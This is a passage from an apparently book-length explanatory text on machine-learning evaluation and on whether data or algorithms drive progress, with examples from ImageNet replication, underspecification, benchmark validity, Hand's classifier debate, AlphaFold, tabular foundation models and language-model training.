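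To prevent leakage, Kapoor and Narayanan propose a 21-question form on which researchers must justify their train-test split, features and choice of test population. They can still fill it in wrongly, but a reviewer can challenge a written claim more easily than an unstated assumption.

### Baselines and metrics

A score means little until we know what a simpler method would have scored. If 30% of the practice's test calls are urgent, answering "can wait" to everyone gives an error of 30%, so the program's 9% is a large improvement. If only 10% are urgent, the same method gives an error of 10%, and the program is barely better.

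A baseline that uses only information that should not matter is also worth testing. If a program that uses only the hour of the call scores almost as well as the full program, the practice should suspect a shortcut. Ranking the pneumonia X-rays by hospital alone is one such baseline.

The choice of metric can reverse a comparison. Here are two constructed programs, tested on the same 2,000 calls:

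| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent calls missed | 20 | 80 |
| Appointments wasted | 160 | 60 |
| Total mistakes | 180 (9%) | 140 (7%) |
| Cost, if one missed call is as bad as 20 wasted appointments | 560 | 1,660 |

B makes fewer mistakes, but A does about a third as much harm. The figure of 20 is a medical judgement, and if nobody makes it, comparing error rates amounts to setting it to 1. AUC measures only how well a program ranks callers, so someone still has to make that judgement when choosing the score above which a caller gets an appointment.

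### Using the same test again

A test also becomes less reliable when people use it to choose between versions of a program. Suppose the practice tries 100 versions that each have a true error of 9% and make independent mistakes. By luck alone, the best of them will typically get about 7.4% of the 2,000 test calls wrong, but its error on new calls will still be 9%. Real versions share many of their mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller. The standard precaution is to choose between versions on a separate validation set and to use the test set once, at the end.

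Researchers cannot take this precaution with a public benchmark, because every new paper builds on ideas that scored well in earlier ones. By 2019, researchers had been competing for almost ten years on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. It was reasonable to suspect that much of the apparent progress came from adapting to those particular test pictures.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked by building new test sets in the same way as the old ones. For ImageNet, they took pictures that people had uploaded to Flickr in about the same period, and gave workers on Mechanical Turk instructions based on the originals. Every model did worse on the 10,000 new pictures, by 11 to 14 percentage points for most, but their order hardly changed:

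| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points, again with little change in the order.

The newest models tended to lose less accuracy than older ones. If reuse of the test had caused the drop, they should have lost the most, because their designers had seen the most earlier results. Each point of improvement on the original ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 the figure was about 1.7. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount, but the progress from one model to the next was real.

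Recht and colleagues suspected that the pictures in their new ImageNet test set were slightly harder than the originals. To show how much this could affect scores, they built three test sets from one pool of correctly labelled pictures. The sets differed only in the share of workers who had to have picked a picture as an example of its category. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set meant to match ImageNet and 3.2 points lower on one where at least 70% of workers had picked each picture. On the most frequently picked pictures, it was 2.1 points higher. This range of 14 points is about as wide as the gap between the worst and best convolutional networks since AlexNet. A detail of how people select test pictures can therefore change a score as much as years of work on algorithms, although it changes all the models' scores in much the same way.

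Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, worked out why the matched set was harder. Recht and colleagues had estimated how often workers would pick each picture by asking only about ten workers per picture, so the estimates were noisy. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping coins. If many fair coins are flipped ten times each, about one in a thousand will land heads every time. Those coins will look like trick coins that always land heads, but about half of their later flips will be tails. Similarly, the unfiltered Flickr pictures were mostly less clear than ImageNet's, so a new picture with a high score was more likely than an ImageNet picture with the same score to have scored too high by chance.

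Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 workers, who picked the original ImageNet pictures 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. Correcting for this difference left 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained. A simpler correction left 4.6 points. On either estimate, most of the drop came from the way the new test was built.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

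The rebuilt ImageNet test compared models with different scores. Underspecification concerns models with the same score, which may still behave differently once conditions change.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a standard model of epidemics. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Data from the first weeks reveal this rate but not β and D separately. In a constructed example, β = 1.3 with D = 1 gives growth of 0.3 per day, and so does β = 0.35 with D = 20. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but about 3% of the population is infected at the peak in the first and about 58% in the second.

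To look for the same problem in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the starting values of the parameters. The 50 networks were almost equally accurate on the standard test, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated copies of the test pictures, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and their standard scores did not predict which would do best. Starting from a network trained on a much larger image collection raised accuracy but did not remove the problem. Across the 30 versions of that network, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary pictures and 1.9 points on pictures with very low contrast.

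They found something similar in a system that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. They trained 15 versions, which all scored about equally well on the standard test. They then changed the recorded time of day in the records used for testing and removed blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. The scores fell and varied more between versions, and two versions that differed only in their random seed mostly changed their decisions about different patients or at different times. The hour of a blood test depends partly on a hospital's routine, so a version that relies on it may fail at another hospital. But a version trained without the times scored just as well on the standard test.

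When a system is underspecified, a sound function can score as well as an unsound one. The shortcut in the practice's early-morning calls was a different problem, because using the symptoms instead lowered the score on the practice's own records.

This is why the test is part of the specification, meaning everything that defines what people want the system to learn. If two functions do equally well on the examples, the loss and the test, the random seed determines which one the system learns. A stress test, which checks behaviour under chosen conditions, lets people make that choice deliberately. The practice could change the hour in each test record and require the program's answer to stay the same. It would then have to reject or retrain any version that failed. Passing one stress test is little guarantee of passing another. D'Amour and colleagues found that results on different stress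 tests for language were mostly weakly related, so someone who knows the job has to think of each requirement separately.

Underspecification also makes it harder to compare algorithms. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of the language model BERT with different random seeds and ran them on StereoSet, a test of social stereotypes. The scores of the best and worst copies were further apart than those of the top six models on the public leaderboard, even though those models differed in size, design and training data. A comparison based on one training run of each algorithm may therefore mostly measure random variation between runs.

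### What language-model benchmarks measure

With a classifier, it is at least clear what the test asks it to do. Benchmarks for language models often claim to measure something much broader, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well they support such claims. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 experts examined the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one:

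| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define what they measure | 78.2% |
| Use a contested definition (among those with one) | 47.8% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Score at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Report uncertainty or a statistical test when comparing results | 16.0% |
| Give evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

These figures are approximate. Two reviewers who rated the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, with a kappa-type score of 0.52, and the review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences. But it is fairly easy to check whether a paper reports any uncertainty, so the 16% is probably close, and it is alarming given how much luck can affect a comparison.

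A reasonable choice of questions can mislead, as one of Bean and colleagues' examples shows. AIME, a mathematics exam that many developers use as a benchmark, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score would not show that a model can handle the same problems with awkward numbers.

Their assessment of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is mostly favourable. Its creators wrote new problems and described clearly what the problems involve. But models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because some of the originals had leaked into training data. Such leakage is usually called contamination when it affects language models. Doing well at school mathematics is also weak evidence of general logical reasoning, which some people take the score to measure.

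*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluating generative AI is a problem of social-science measurement. Social scientists start with a broad idea, narrow it to an explicit definition, design an instrument to measure it, and then collect measurements. AI researchers often go straight from the idea to the instrument. StereoSet, for example, had a general definition of a stereotype but left paid workers to decide whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one. The workers may have disagreed, so it is unclear what the scores mean.

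In one example, Wallach and colleagues measure how much a system's output demeans certain social groups. They define demeaning output by particular patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or a disease, and count how often each occurs. People from those groups can then object to the definition without reading any code. Some might point out that it omits slurs or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational".

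Wallach and colleagues also answer the objection that existing evaluations "kind of work", saying this is no longer good enough now that people use the systems in so many real settings. That is a good reason to want better tests, but they argue from examples and do not show that benchmarks designed in their way predict performance in use better than existing ones. A precise definition can still be wrong, and the main advantage of writing one down is that other people can see the choice and dispute it.

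### The case for shared tests

Shared tests have served machine learning well. If everyone uses the same training data, metric and hidden test cases, nobody can win by choosing an easier test. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend this arrangement to other sciences, partly because an independent organiser has less reason to make mistakes that make the results look better. They also warn that it can lead researchers to focus on one number and neglect everything else. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), benchmarks began as a tool for deciding what to fund and became the dominant way to evaluate models and coordinate research.

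In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), Moritz Hardt, who studies benchmarks at a Max Planck institute in Germany, takes seriously the usual complaints that fixed tests can narrow research and encourage people to exploit quirks of the data, but also asks why benchmarks worked anyway. Part of the answer, according to Agenda Bookshop's summary of the book, is that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models, not the individual scores. The ImageNet replication fits this view well, since the scores fell by more than ten points but the ranking barely changed.

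A test can rank models correctly without measuring each one's performance accurately. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that when labellers make mistakes, the best way to compare models is to collect one label per example rather than several. Random errors don't favour the worse model, so the money is better spent on more examples, though this does not help with systematic errors. The paper also reports a proof that a popular alternative, repeatedly adding examples that the current models get wrong, can stop producing progress after a few rounds.

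Rankings are least reliable among the top few models with nearly equal scores, where developers most want to use them. They may also fail to carry over to a very different population. Still, if one algorithm has beaten another by a wide margin on several shared tests, the practice has good reason to try the better one first. But to decide whether to let the program answer the phones, the practice needs an actual error rate, measured by comparing the program's decisions about the practice's own callers with a panel's view of who needed a doctor.

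## Choosing the learning algorithm

Having a panel judge the practice's own callers would also show whether a more powerful algorithm is worth using in place of the weighted sum. In the constructed table, a perfect algorithm removed only 3 of the 25 points of error. With real data nobody knows the lowest possible error, but researchers can compare a very simple method with the best one anyone has found. The simple method usually comes close to the best one on tables of features that people chose, but not on photographs or protein sequences.

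### One question per case

Around 1990, some of the leading programs for learning from tables built decision trees, which classify a case by asking a series of questions about its features. *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (Holte, 1993) tested a program called 1R that asks about only one feature. 1R makes a rule for each feature by finding the most common label for each value or range of values, then keeps the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. For the practice, it might produce the rule "book anyone with a temperature above 38.5".

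Holte compared 1R with C4, a leading tree program, on 16 popular datasets. C4 was right more often by 5.7 percentage points on average, but two datasets account for much of that. On the other 14, the average gap was 3.1 points. Some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

| Task | Always the most common label | 1R | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party of members of Congress, from their votes | 61.4 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
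| The same, without the most informative vote | 61.4 | 86.8 | 89.4 |
| Poisonous or edible mushrooms | 51.8 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Return of breast cancer | 70.3 | 68.7 | 72.0 |
| Soybean diseases | 36.2 | 81.0 | 97.5 |
| Chess endgames | 52.2 | 67.6 | 99.2 |

The first two rows use the same dataset with and without one feature, a single vote. Removing that vote lowered C4's accuracy by 6.2 points, while switching from C4 to 1R lowered accuracy by 0.4 points with the vote and 2.6 without it.

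A single question misses information in the chess data because who wins an endgame depends on combinations of features. But a chess expert had designed those features while working with a tree-learning program, to make a hard problem easy. The more complex algorithm therefore had its biggest success on data prepared for that kind of algorithm.

*In Defense of C4.5* (Elomaa, 1994) replied that the gap between 1R and C4's successor was still significant, though small in absolute terms. On the mushroom data, for example, a gap of 1.6 points means that 1R misclassifies about one mushroom in 60 and C4 misclassifies none, which matters if people use the predictions to decide which mushrooms to eat.

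A later note, *Elaboration on Two Points* (Holte, 2006), compared trees with one question to trees with up to two on 15 datasets. The second question usually added less accuracy than the first, but on four datasets it added more. On the chess dataset, for example, the first added 13.9 points and the second another 20.8. Holte advises starting with the simplest rules and moving on only if they are not good enough.

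### How much a weighted sum captures

The statistician David Hand made a broader case against sophisticated classifiers, drawing on long experience with bank lending. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, measures how much of the achievable improvement a simple method captures:

```
share captured = (m0 − mL) / (m0 − mT)
```

Here m0 is the error from giving every case the most common label, and mT is the lowest error that Hand could find in the literature. The simple method, with error mL, is linear discriminant analysis, which dates from 1936 and, like the practice's program, compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. Suppose 30% of the practice's winter calls are urgent, so that m0 is 30%. If mL is 9% and the best possible error is 6%, the weighted sum removes 21 of the 24 percentage points of avoidable error, or 87.5%.

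Hand applied the measure to ten randomly chosen datasets. The share was never below 85%, and it was above 90% in seven of them. Five of the ten are below, with a last column that divides the error of the linear method by the best error:

| Dataset | Most common label | Linear method | Best published | Share captured | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image segmentation | 76.0% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 91% | 5.9 |
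| Satellite images | 75.8% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 89% | 1.9 |
| DNA splice sites | 47.5% | 5.7% | 3.3% | 95% | 1.7 |
| Diabetes | 35.0% | 22.1% | 19.8% | 85% | 1.1 |
| Heart disease | 56.0% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 100% | 1.0 |

The best published errors are probably a little too low, because each is the lowest from many attempts on the same data. The true shares may therefore be even higher.

The shares are high partly because useful features tend to overlap. Hand considers a case where all features are equally correlated with the quantity to be predicted and equally correlated with each other. If both correlations are 0.5, the first feature explains 25% of the variation, the second adds 8.3 percentage points, the third 4.2 and the fourth 2.5.

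The exact weights often matter little too. Hand proves that if no weight is negative, the correlation between a weighted sum of standardised features and their plain average is at least the smallest row average in the features' correlation table. If four features all correlate with each other at 0.8, each row average is (1 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.85, so the correlation is at least 0.85. Even the best non-negative weights would therefore order the callers in much the same way as adding up the features.

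This pattern doesn't always hold. In *Comment*, one of four published replies to Hand, Stine (2006) constructs four features that predict equally well on their own but share noise that cancels when they are added together. One feature explains 3% of the variation, two explain 11%, three explain 24% and all four explain 100%. Stine claims only that invented examples can support either side, not that this one is more natural than Hand's. Stine also warns that people who look only for simple models will find only simple models.

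By 2012, practitioners had a rule of thumb that a simple algorithm with lots of data beats a sophisticated one with a modest amount. This is sensible advice when more data is easy to get. But an algorithm limited to a fixed family of simple functions eventually stops improving, however many examples it gets, so a more sophisticated one can still do better.

An informal test on even simpler problems gave a similar result to Holte's. A machine-learning practitioner took four common datasets, kept one feature from each to predict one quantity, and drew 25 plausible curves by hand through each set of training points. The practitioner then compared the average of the curves with six standard methods, including random forests and a neural network. On flower measurements, the hand-drawn curves had a typical error of 0.181, compared with 0.182 to 0.192 for the six methods. On the other three datasets,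 the error of the drawings was also within the algorithms' range or level with it. Nobody can draw a curve through 60 features as they can through one, so the test gives no evidence about harder problems.

### Is the remainder worth having?

Hand's second argument is that the last few points often disappear in use, because the data represent a slightly different problem from the one people have. Using personal loans that a large UK bank made between 1993 and 1997, Hand trained a decision tree and the linear method on 2,500 early customers and followed both as more customers arrived. The tree was better at first, but its lead had faded by about the 40,000th customer. Because the loans ran for two years, the bank would not have known which early customers were good until roughly the time when the 40,000th applied, so the tree would have lost its advantage by the time the bank could first use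 it.

Uncertain labels can also matter more than the choice of algorithm. Suppose that a missed urgent call is 20 times as bad as a wasted appointment. The practice should then book anyone whose chance of needing a doctor is above 1 in 21, or 4.8%. If nurses give the wrong label to a random 5% of all calls, a caller who certainly doesn't need a doctor still has a 5% chance of the label "today". A program that estimated the chance of each label perfectly would therefore book everybody. (This is a constructed case, but it follows from Hand's general formula for how label errors push estimated odds towards even.)

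Class definitions can also change. Lenders commonly say that a customer has defaulted after falling three months behind, but four months might suit a different economy better. If lenders make that change, a model that fits the three-month definition very closely will have learned details that no longer apply.

In *Comment* (2006), Jerome Friedman accepts most of these premises but not the conclusion. Friedman, who developed gradient boosting, one of the most successful methods for tables, looks at the error ratios instead of the shares. In six of Hand's ten datasets, the linear method makes at least 45% more errors than the best one. If one program for reading postcodes makes twice as many errors as another, the post office pays twice as much to deal with misdirected letters, no matter how bad a program with no information would have been.

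Friedman adds that error rates hide some of the benefit of flexible methods. To get a label right, a program only has to put its estimated probability on the correct side of a threshold, but a lender that wants to rank customers needs the probabilities themselves. As for shifting populations, modern methods have a setting that limits how closely they fit the training data. Turning it up makes them as simple as needed, and there is no reason the fixed simplicity of an old method should be the right amount.

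Hand (2006), in *Rejoinder*, calls this a disagreement over whether the glass is half full or half empty. Hand concedes the postcode example, since handwriting probably changes slowly. But Hand would not put much trust in a cut from 0.1% to 0.01% in a field where a small change in the population could erase it. The modern method also has no advantage if nobody knows how far to turn up the setting.

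Lenders have behaved as Hand would expect. Gayler (2006), a credit-scoring practitioner, points out in *Comment* that if a better technique helped one lender, others would soon copy it. Yet most lenders still used simple regression models. The oldest records used to build a model were often three years old when it went into service, and lenders then used it for another three years or more. As a compromise, Gayler suggests using the linear method for the main prediction and training a tree only on what that method leaves unexplained, which limits the damage if the tree's patterns stop holding.

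Friedman writes that getting good, representative training data generally matters more than the choice of classifier, although the best classifier can add a considerable benefit once such data exist. Hand, who argues the other side, agrees, and suspects that adding a few well-chosen features would usually help more than any change of method. Their agreement is the best evidence in this exchange for the middle form of the thesis.

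But Hand and Friedman also work on different kinds of problem. Hand's examples come from lending and fraud, where people change their behaviour, while Friedman has in mind science and engineering, where the laws behind the data tend to stay the same.

### The 2012 ImageNet contest

For the 2012 ImageNet contest, entrants received about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Their programs could give five answers for each new photograph, and the organisers counted an error if none of the five was right. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network, now called AlexNet. Their system, trained only on the contest's photographs, got 16.4% of the new ones wrong. The best rival got 26.2% wrong, about the same as the previous year's winner.

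Their official winning error rate was 15.3%, which they reached by adding two networks first trained on the full ImageNet collection of some 15 million pictures. So the change of algorithm lowered the error by about 10 points, and the extra networks, with their much larger training set, lowered it by only about one more.

AlexNet's rivals turned each photograph into features that engineers had designed, such as counts of edges in different directions, and fitted a classifier to them. AlexNet learned both the features and the classifier from the pixels. It had 60 million parameters and trained for five or six days on two graphics cards. It was a convolutional network, a design more than twenty years old by then, but nobody had trained one this large on so many photographs.

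This result would not have stood out as a breakthrough on Hand's measure. Five random guesses among 1,000 equally common categories are wrong 99.5% of the time, so the best rival had already captured (99.5 − 26.2) / (99.5 − 16.4), or 88%, of the improvement over guessing. That share is within the range of Hand's ten datasets. Yet within a few years, nearly everyone working on image recognition had switched to such networks. The remaining improvement can therefore be very valuable even when a rival method has already captured most of it.

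Nor did the later gains disappear when Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test with new pictures, since the order of the networks hardly moved.

The dataset mattered too. A network with 60 million parameters would have memorised one of the small collections of the early 2000s. Even with 1.2 million photographs, AlexNet's designers had to train it on shifted and mirrored copies of them to keep it from overfitting. With the images fixed, the algorithm cut the contest's errors by more than a third, but it could do so only because someone had collected those images.

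### Protein structures

Holte excluded hard real-world problems from the claim for simple rules. The best-known example in 1993 was predicting a protein's local structure from its sequence. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and what it does in the body depends largely on that shape.

Since 1994, research groups have tested their methods for predicting protein structure every two years in a contest called CASP. In the 14th round, in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100. The score is roughly the percentage of amino acids placed close to their true position. For the hardest proteins, its median was 87, while the best system of 2018, an earlier AlphaFold, had scored just under 60. AlphaFold 2's typical error in the position of the chain was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), compared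 with 2.8 for the next best group in 2020.

AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that then held about 170,000 measured structures. Its rivals could use the same archive and public databases of protein sequences, so a special dataset does not explain its lead. But DeepMind had a lot of computing power, and it also trained the network on some of the network's own confident predictions for sequences without a known structure. This comparison is therefore less clean than the ImageNet one, although the algorithm itself produced those extra examples.

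Much of the useful information was in the sequences of related proteins from different species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, they often mutate together, so pairs that change together are probably neighbours. Researchers had known this for years, and many earlier systems used such pairs to estimate distances between amino acids, then searched separately for a shape that fitted those distances. AlphaFold 2 passes information back and forth between the related sequences and a map of all the amino-acid pairs, and produces the positions of the atoms within the same network. Training can therefore use errors in the final shape to adjust every earlier stage.

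The data had taken half a century to collect. The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with a handful of structures, and a single new one could take a laboratory months or years. The labels were measurements of what people wanted to know, so there was almost no proxy gap, apart from some differences between a protein in a crystal and the same protein in a cell.

CASP also avoids most of the faults of ordinary tests. The organisers collect protein sequences whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet published, so nobody can train on the answers. Independent assessors score the predictions. Without CASP, DeepMind would have found it much harder to convince biologists, who had heard claims of success before. AlphaFold 2 shows how much an algorithm can add to a fixed set of data, but few fields have data or tests this good.

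### Tables in 2025 and 2026

The practice's records are tables, so recent work on tables is a better guide to what a new algorithm could do for them than work on photographs or proteins. For many years, the usual first choice for tables was gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark that its maintainers keep updating, still found them strong in mid-2025. Neural networks had caught up when given enough computing time, and a new kind of model did best on the smaller datasets.

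The new models, called tabular foundation models, are trained in advance. The best known, TabPFN, is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) explains that TabPFN trains on a huge number of artificial tables, which its makers generate from random networks of causes and effects. The practice would give the model its labelled records together with the new callers' data, and the model would predict their labels without changing its parameters.

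*TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that the second version of TabPFN was the first such model to beat carefully tuned boosted trees on standard benchmarks, with tables of up to 10,000 rows. The third version accepts a million rows. Prior Labs, the company behind the model, reports in *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) that this version ranked first among 89 methods on TabArena. It won 96% of its comparisons with the best method of any other type, a neural network.

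A win rate measures how often a model wins but not by how much. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports scores for TabPFN-3 and a standard version of boosted trees on medical data. TabPFN-3 led 0.842 to 0.828 on a diabetes dataset and 0.901 to 0.885 on heart disease, but both leads were smaller than the variation between runs. On two large intensive care datasets, it trailed 0.792 to 0.819 and 0.759 to 0.792. Differences of this size are typical of the remainder that Hand and Friedman argued about.

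*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested the new models in Hand's own field, comparing 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. TabPFN-3 and a similar model, TabICLv2, had the best average results without any tuning. Their advantage was largest on datasets with few records or few defaults, which is useful for a lender with a new product. But the study used cross-validation, so the test loans resembled the training loans, and the results do not resolve Hand's objection that next year's borrowers will be different.

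A benchmark called BeyondArena tests models on later dates or on groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 ranks first overall. Ordinary tuned neural networks still lead on large datasets and on those split by group or date, although their lead mostly disappears on datasets with fewer than 100,000 rows.

These comparisons also depend on careful data selection. According to *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026), the 51 datasets in TabArena came from a manual search for tables without leakage, wrong labels or duplicates. On tables that clean, the algorithm is most of what remains to be improved. A typical company would first have to fix those faults in its records.

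For the practice, TabPFN is a victory for algorithms, because the practice gets better predictions from the same records. It is less obviously one for TabPFN's makers, who had to design the artificial tables used to train it. Prior Labs lists changes to those tables among the reasons version 3.5 improved, along with a wider network, a better encoding of the numbers and joint training on two types of task.

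### Do breakthroughs follow datasets?

In the Edge essay, Wissner-Gross tries to settle the question with dates. For six famous advances, the essay counts the years since someone proposed the key algorithm and the years since the key dataset became available:

| Advance | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
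| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet names objects in photographs, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18.2 | 2.7 |

The essay offers the hypothesis that a lack of suitable data held back these breakthroughs, since they came 18 years after the algorithms but within three years of the right data. This is plausible for some of the cases. But six cases are few, and Wissner-Gross chose them from the most publicised advances without giving a rule for which to include. The list includes no large datasets that led to nothing.

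The dates are a bigger problem, because the two columns use different standards. An algorithm's age runs from its earliest recognisable ancestor, so GoogLeNet gets 25 years as a variant of a 1989 network, although its own design was new in 2014. A dataset's age runs from its latest version, so Watson's text gets one year because it was updated in 2010, although it included Wikipedia (begun in 2001) and Project Gutenberg (begun in 1971). If both columns used the first standard, Watson's data would be older than its algorithm.

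AlphaFold 2 shows how much the choice of a dataset's date can change the result. In 2020, the Protein Data Bank was 49 years old, and the transformer, which inspired much of the network's design, was three. Counting from the archive's founding suggests that the breakthrough depended on a new algorithm. But the archive adds structures every week, so by the standard the essay applies to Watson, the dataset was brand new.

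Some of the gaps are also short because of how people define success. GoogLeNet's achievement was a score on ImageNet, and the Atari program's was a score on a particular set of games. Neither could have happened before its benchmark existed, and researchers tend to replace a benchmark within a few years of mastering it, so any advance of this type will seem to follow quickly from its dataset. The Atari games were also a place for programs to practise rather than a collection of examples.

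Finally, the long delay before algorithms led to breakthroughs may have been due to hardware. Deep Blue relied on special chips that examined about 200 million chess positions a second, and AlexNet needed graphics cards that did not exist in 1989. The essay mentions adapting old algorithms to the hardware of the day, but its averages cannot show whether data or computing power was the bottleneck.

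### When the algorithm matters

AlexNet and AlphaFold 2 both worked with raw inputs that contained far more information than earlier methods could extract. A photograph is a grid of hundreds of thousands of numbers, and any single pixel is little help in telling whether the photograph shows a cat. By contrast, someone has already picked the practice's four features because each is related to urgency on its own, and a weighted sum captures most of the information in them.

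Valid labels were just as necessary, since a better predictor of medical costs would still have chosen the wrong patients. ImageNet's labels contained many mistakes, but they mostly recorded what the contest's organizers wanted to know, so fitting them better was real progress.

Both systems also had enough examples to estimate millions of parameters. TabPFN, an apparent exception because it does best on small tables, has already learned from artificial tables how features and labels tend to be related. A few hundred real records would not be enough to learn this.

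The new method also has to use information that the old one could not. AlexNet replaced hand-designed features with learned ones, and AlphaFold 2 made better use of mutations that occur together. On a smaller scale, C4 could combine features of a chess position that 1R had to consider one at a time. When no such information is left, a better algorithm can only adjust the weights, and Hand's result about plain averages suggests that this may achieve little.

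The choice of algorithm would matter a great deal if the practice recorded its calls. At 8,000 measurements per second, which is normal for telephone sound, a three-minute call is 1.44 million air-pressure readings. These may reveal whether the caller is short of breath, even though nobody asked. A weighted sum of the readings would be useless for detecting this, while a network that has learned to process speech might detect it from the caller's first sentence. But the algorithm would matter this much only because the practice had decided to collect something new.

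## Data and training recipe compared in language models

The medical practice would have to start recording its calls before a speech network could learn from them, whereas developers of language models could use the trillions of words that people had already put on the web. Researchers can change which of those words a model trains on while keeping the training recipe (the architecture, optimizer and settings) fixed, or change the recipe and keep the data. Language models therefore offer an unusually direct test of the middle form of the thesis.

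### How text supplies its own labels

In its first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict text one token at a time. Given "the patient has a high", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which often has about 50,000 entries. If the next token is "fever", the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to "fever", so it is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 2.3 for 10%. A model that gave all 50,000 tokens equal probability would have a loss of 10.8.

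The next token serves as the label, so whoever chooses the training text also chooses the labels. An encyclopaedia and a conspiracy forum supply different "correct" continuations of "the Earth is". The next token is also a proxy for what users want, which is a sound answer or a working program rather than the most likely continuation of a web page.

Researchers comparing two corpora need to test the resulting models on the same tasks or the same separate text. The training loss can't show which corpus is better, because a corpus that repeated one sentence forever would soon give a loss near zero and teach the model almost nothing.

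### Compute-efficiency gains

Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token of training text. Training a model with 412 million parameters on 8.2 billion tokens therefore takes 6 × 412 million × 8.2 billion, or about 2 × 10^19, operations. A compute-efficiency gain is the factor by which a change cuts the computation needed to reach a given score. If the old method needs 8 × 10^18 operations to score 40% on a test and the new one needs 2 × 10^18, the gain is 4.

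The research group Epoch AI explains improvements in language models in its newsletter with a graph of capability against computation, on which an improvement moves the curve to the left. The gain is the same at every computing budget only if the old and new curves are parallel. Otherwise, a single number for the gain is valid only for the budget at which it was measured.

The newsletter's best guess is that the computation needed for a given capability falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. This gain is usually called "algorithmic progress", but it includes all improvement not explained by growth in computation. DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years after GPT-2, so a tenfold yearly gain would make it about a million times as efficient. The differences between their algorithms seem too small to explain a gain that large.

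Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data, and Epoch AI considers his argument the best case for that view. Developers have moved from almost unfiltered web pages to heavily processed and often artificial text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do. Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. Developers also spend heavily on data, and two data-labelling firms each had revenue of around $1 billion a year.

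Millidge offered this as a judgement from experience. Qwen3 also had a larger dataset than Llama 2, so that comparison doesn't separate the amount of text from its quality. Developers' spending on data shows only what they expect to gain from it. But Millidge also proposed testing the claim properly by training old and new recipes on both old and new datasets with the same amount of computation.

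### Forty-nine combinations

In an experiment of this kind, published in September 2026, Patel and Han chose one openly published recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, which has a better optimizer and better ways of encoding word order and keeping the network's internal values in a workable range. The corpora run from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb comes from a far larger crawl, filtered by a classifier trained to predict which text will improve a model.

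Comparing the 2019 recipe and corpus with the 2025 pair would show only the total improvement. In a crossed experiment, researchers train models with every recipe on every corpus, here 7 × 7 = 49 combinations. They can then measure the effect of changing the recipe while the corpus stays fixed, and vice versa, and check whether a new recipe helps only with new data.

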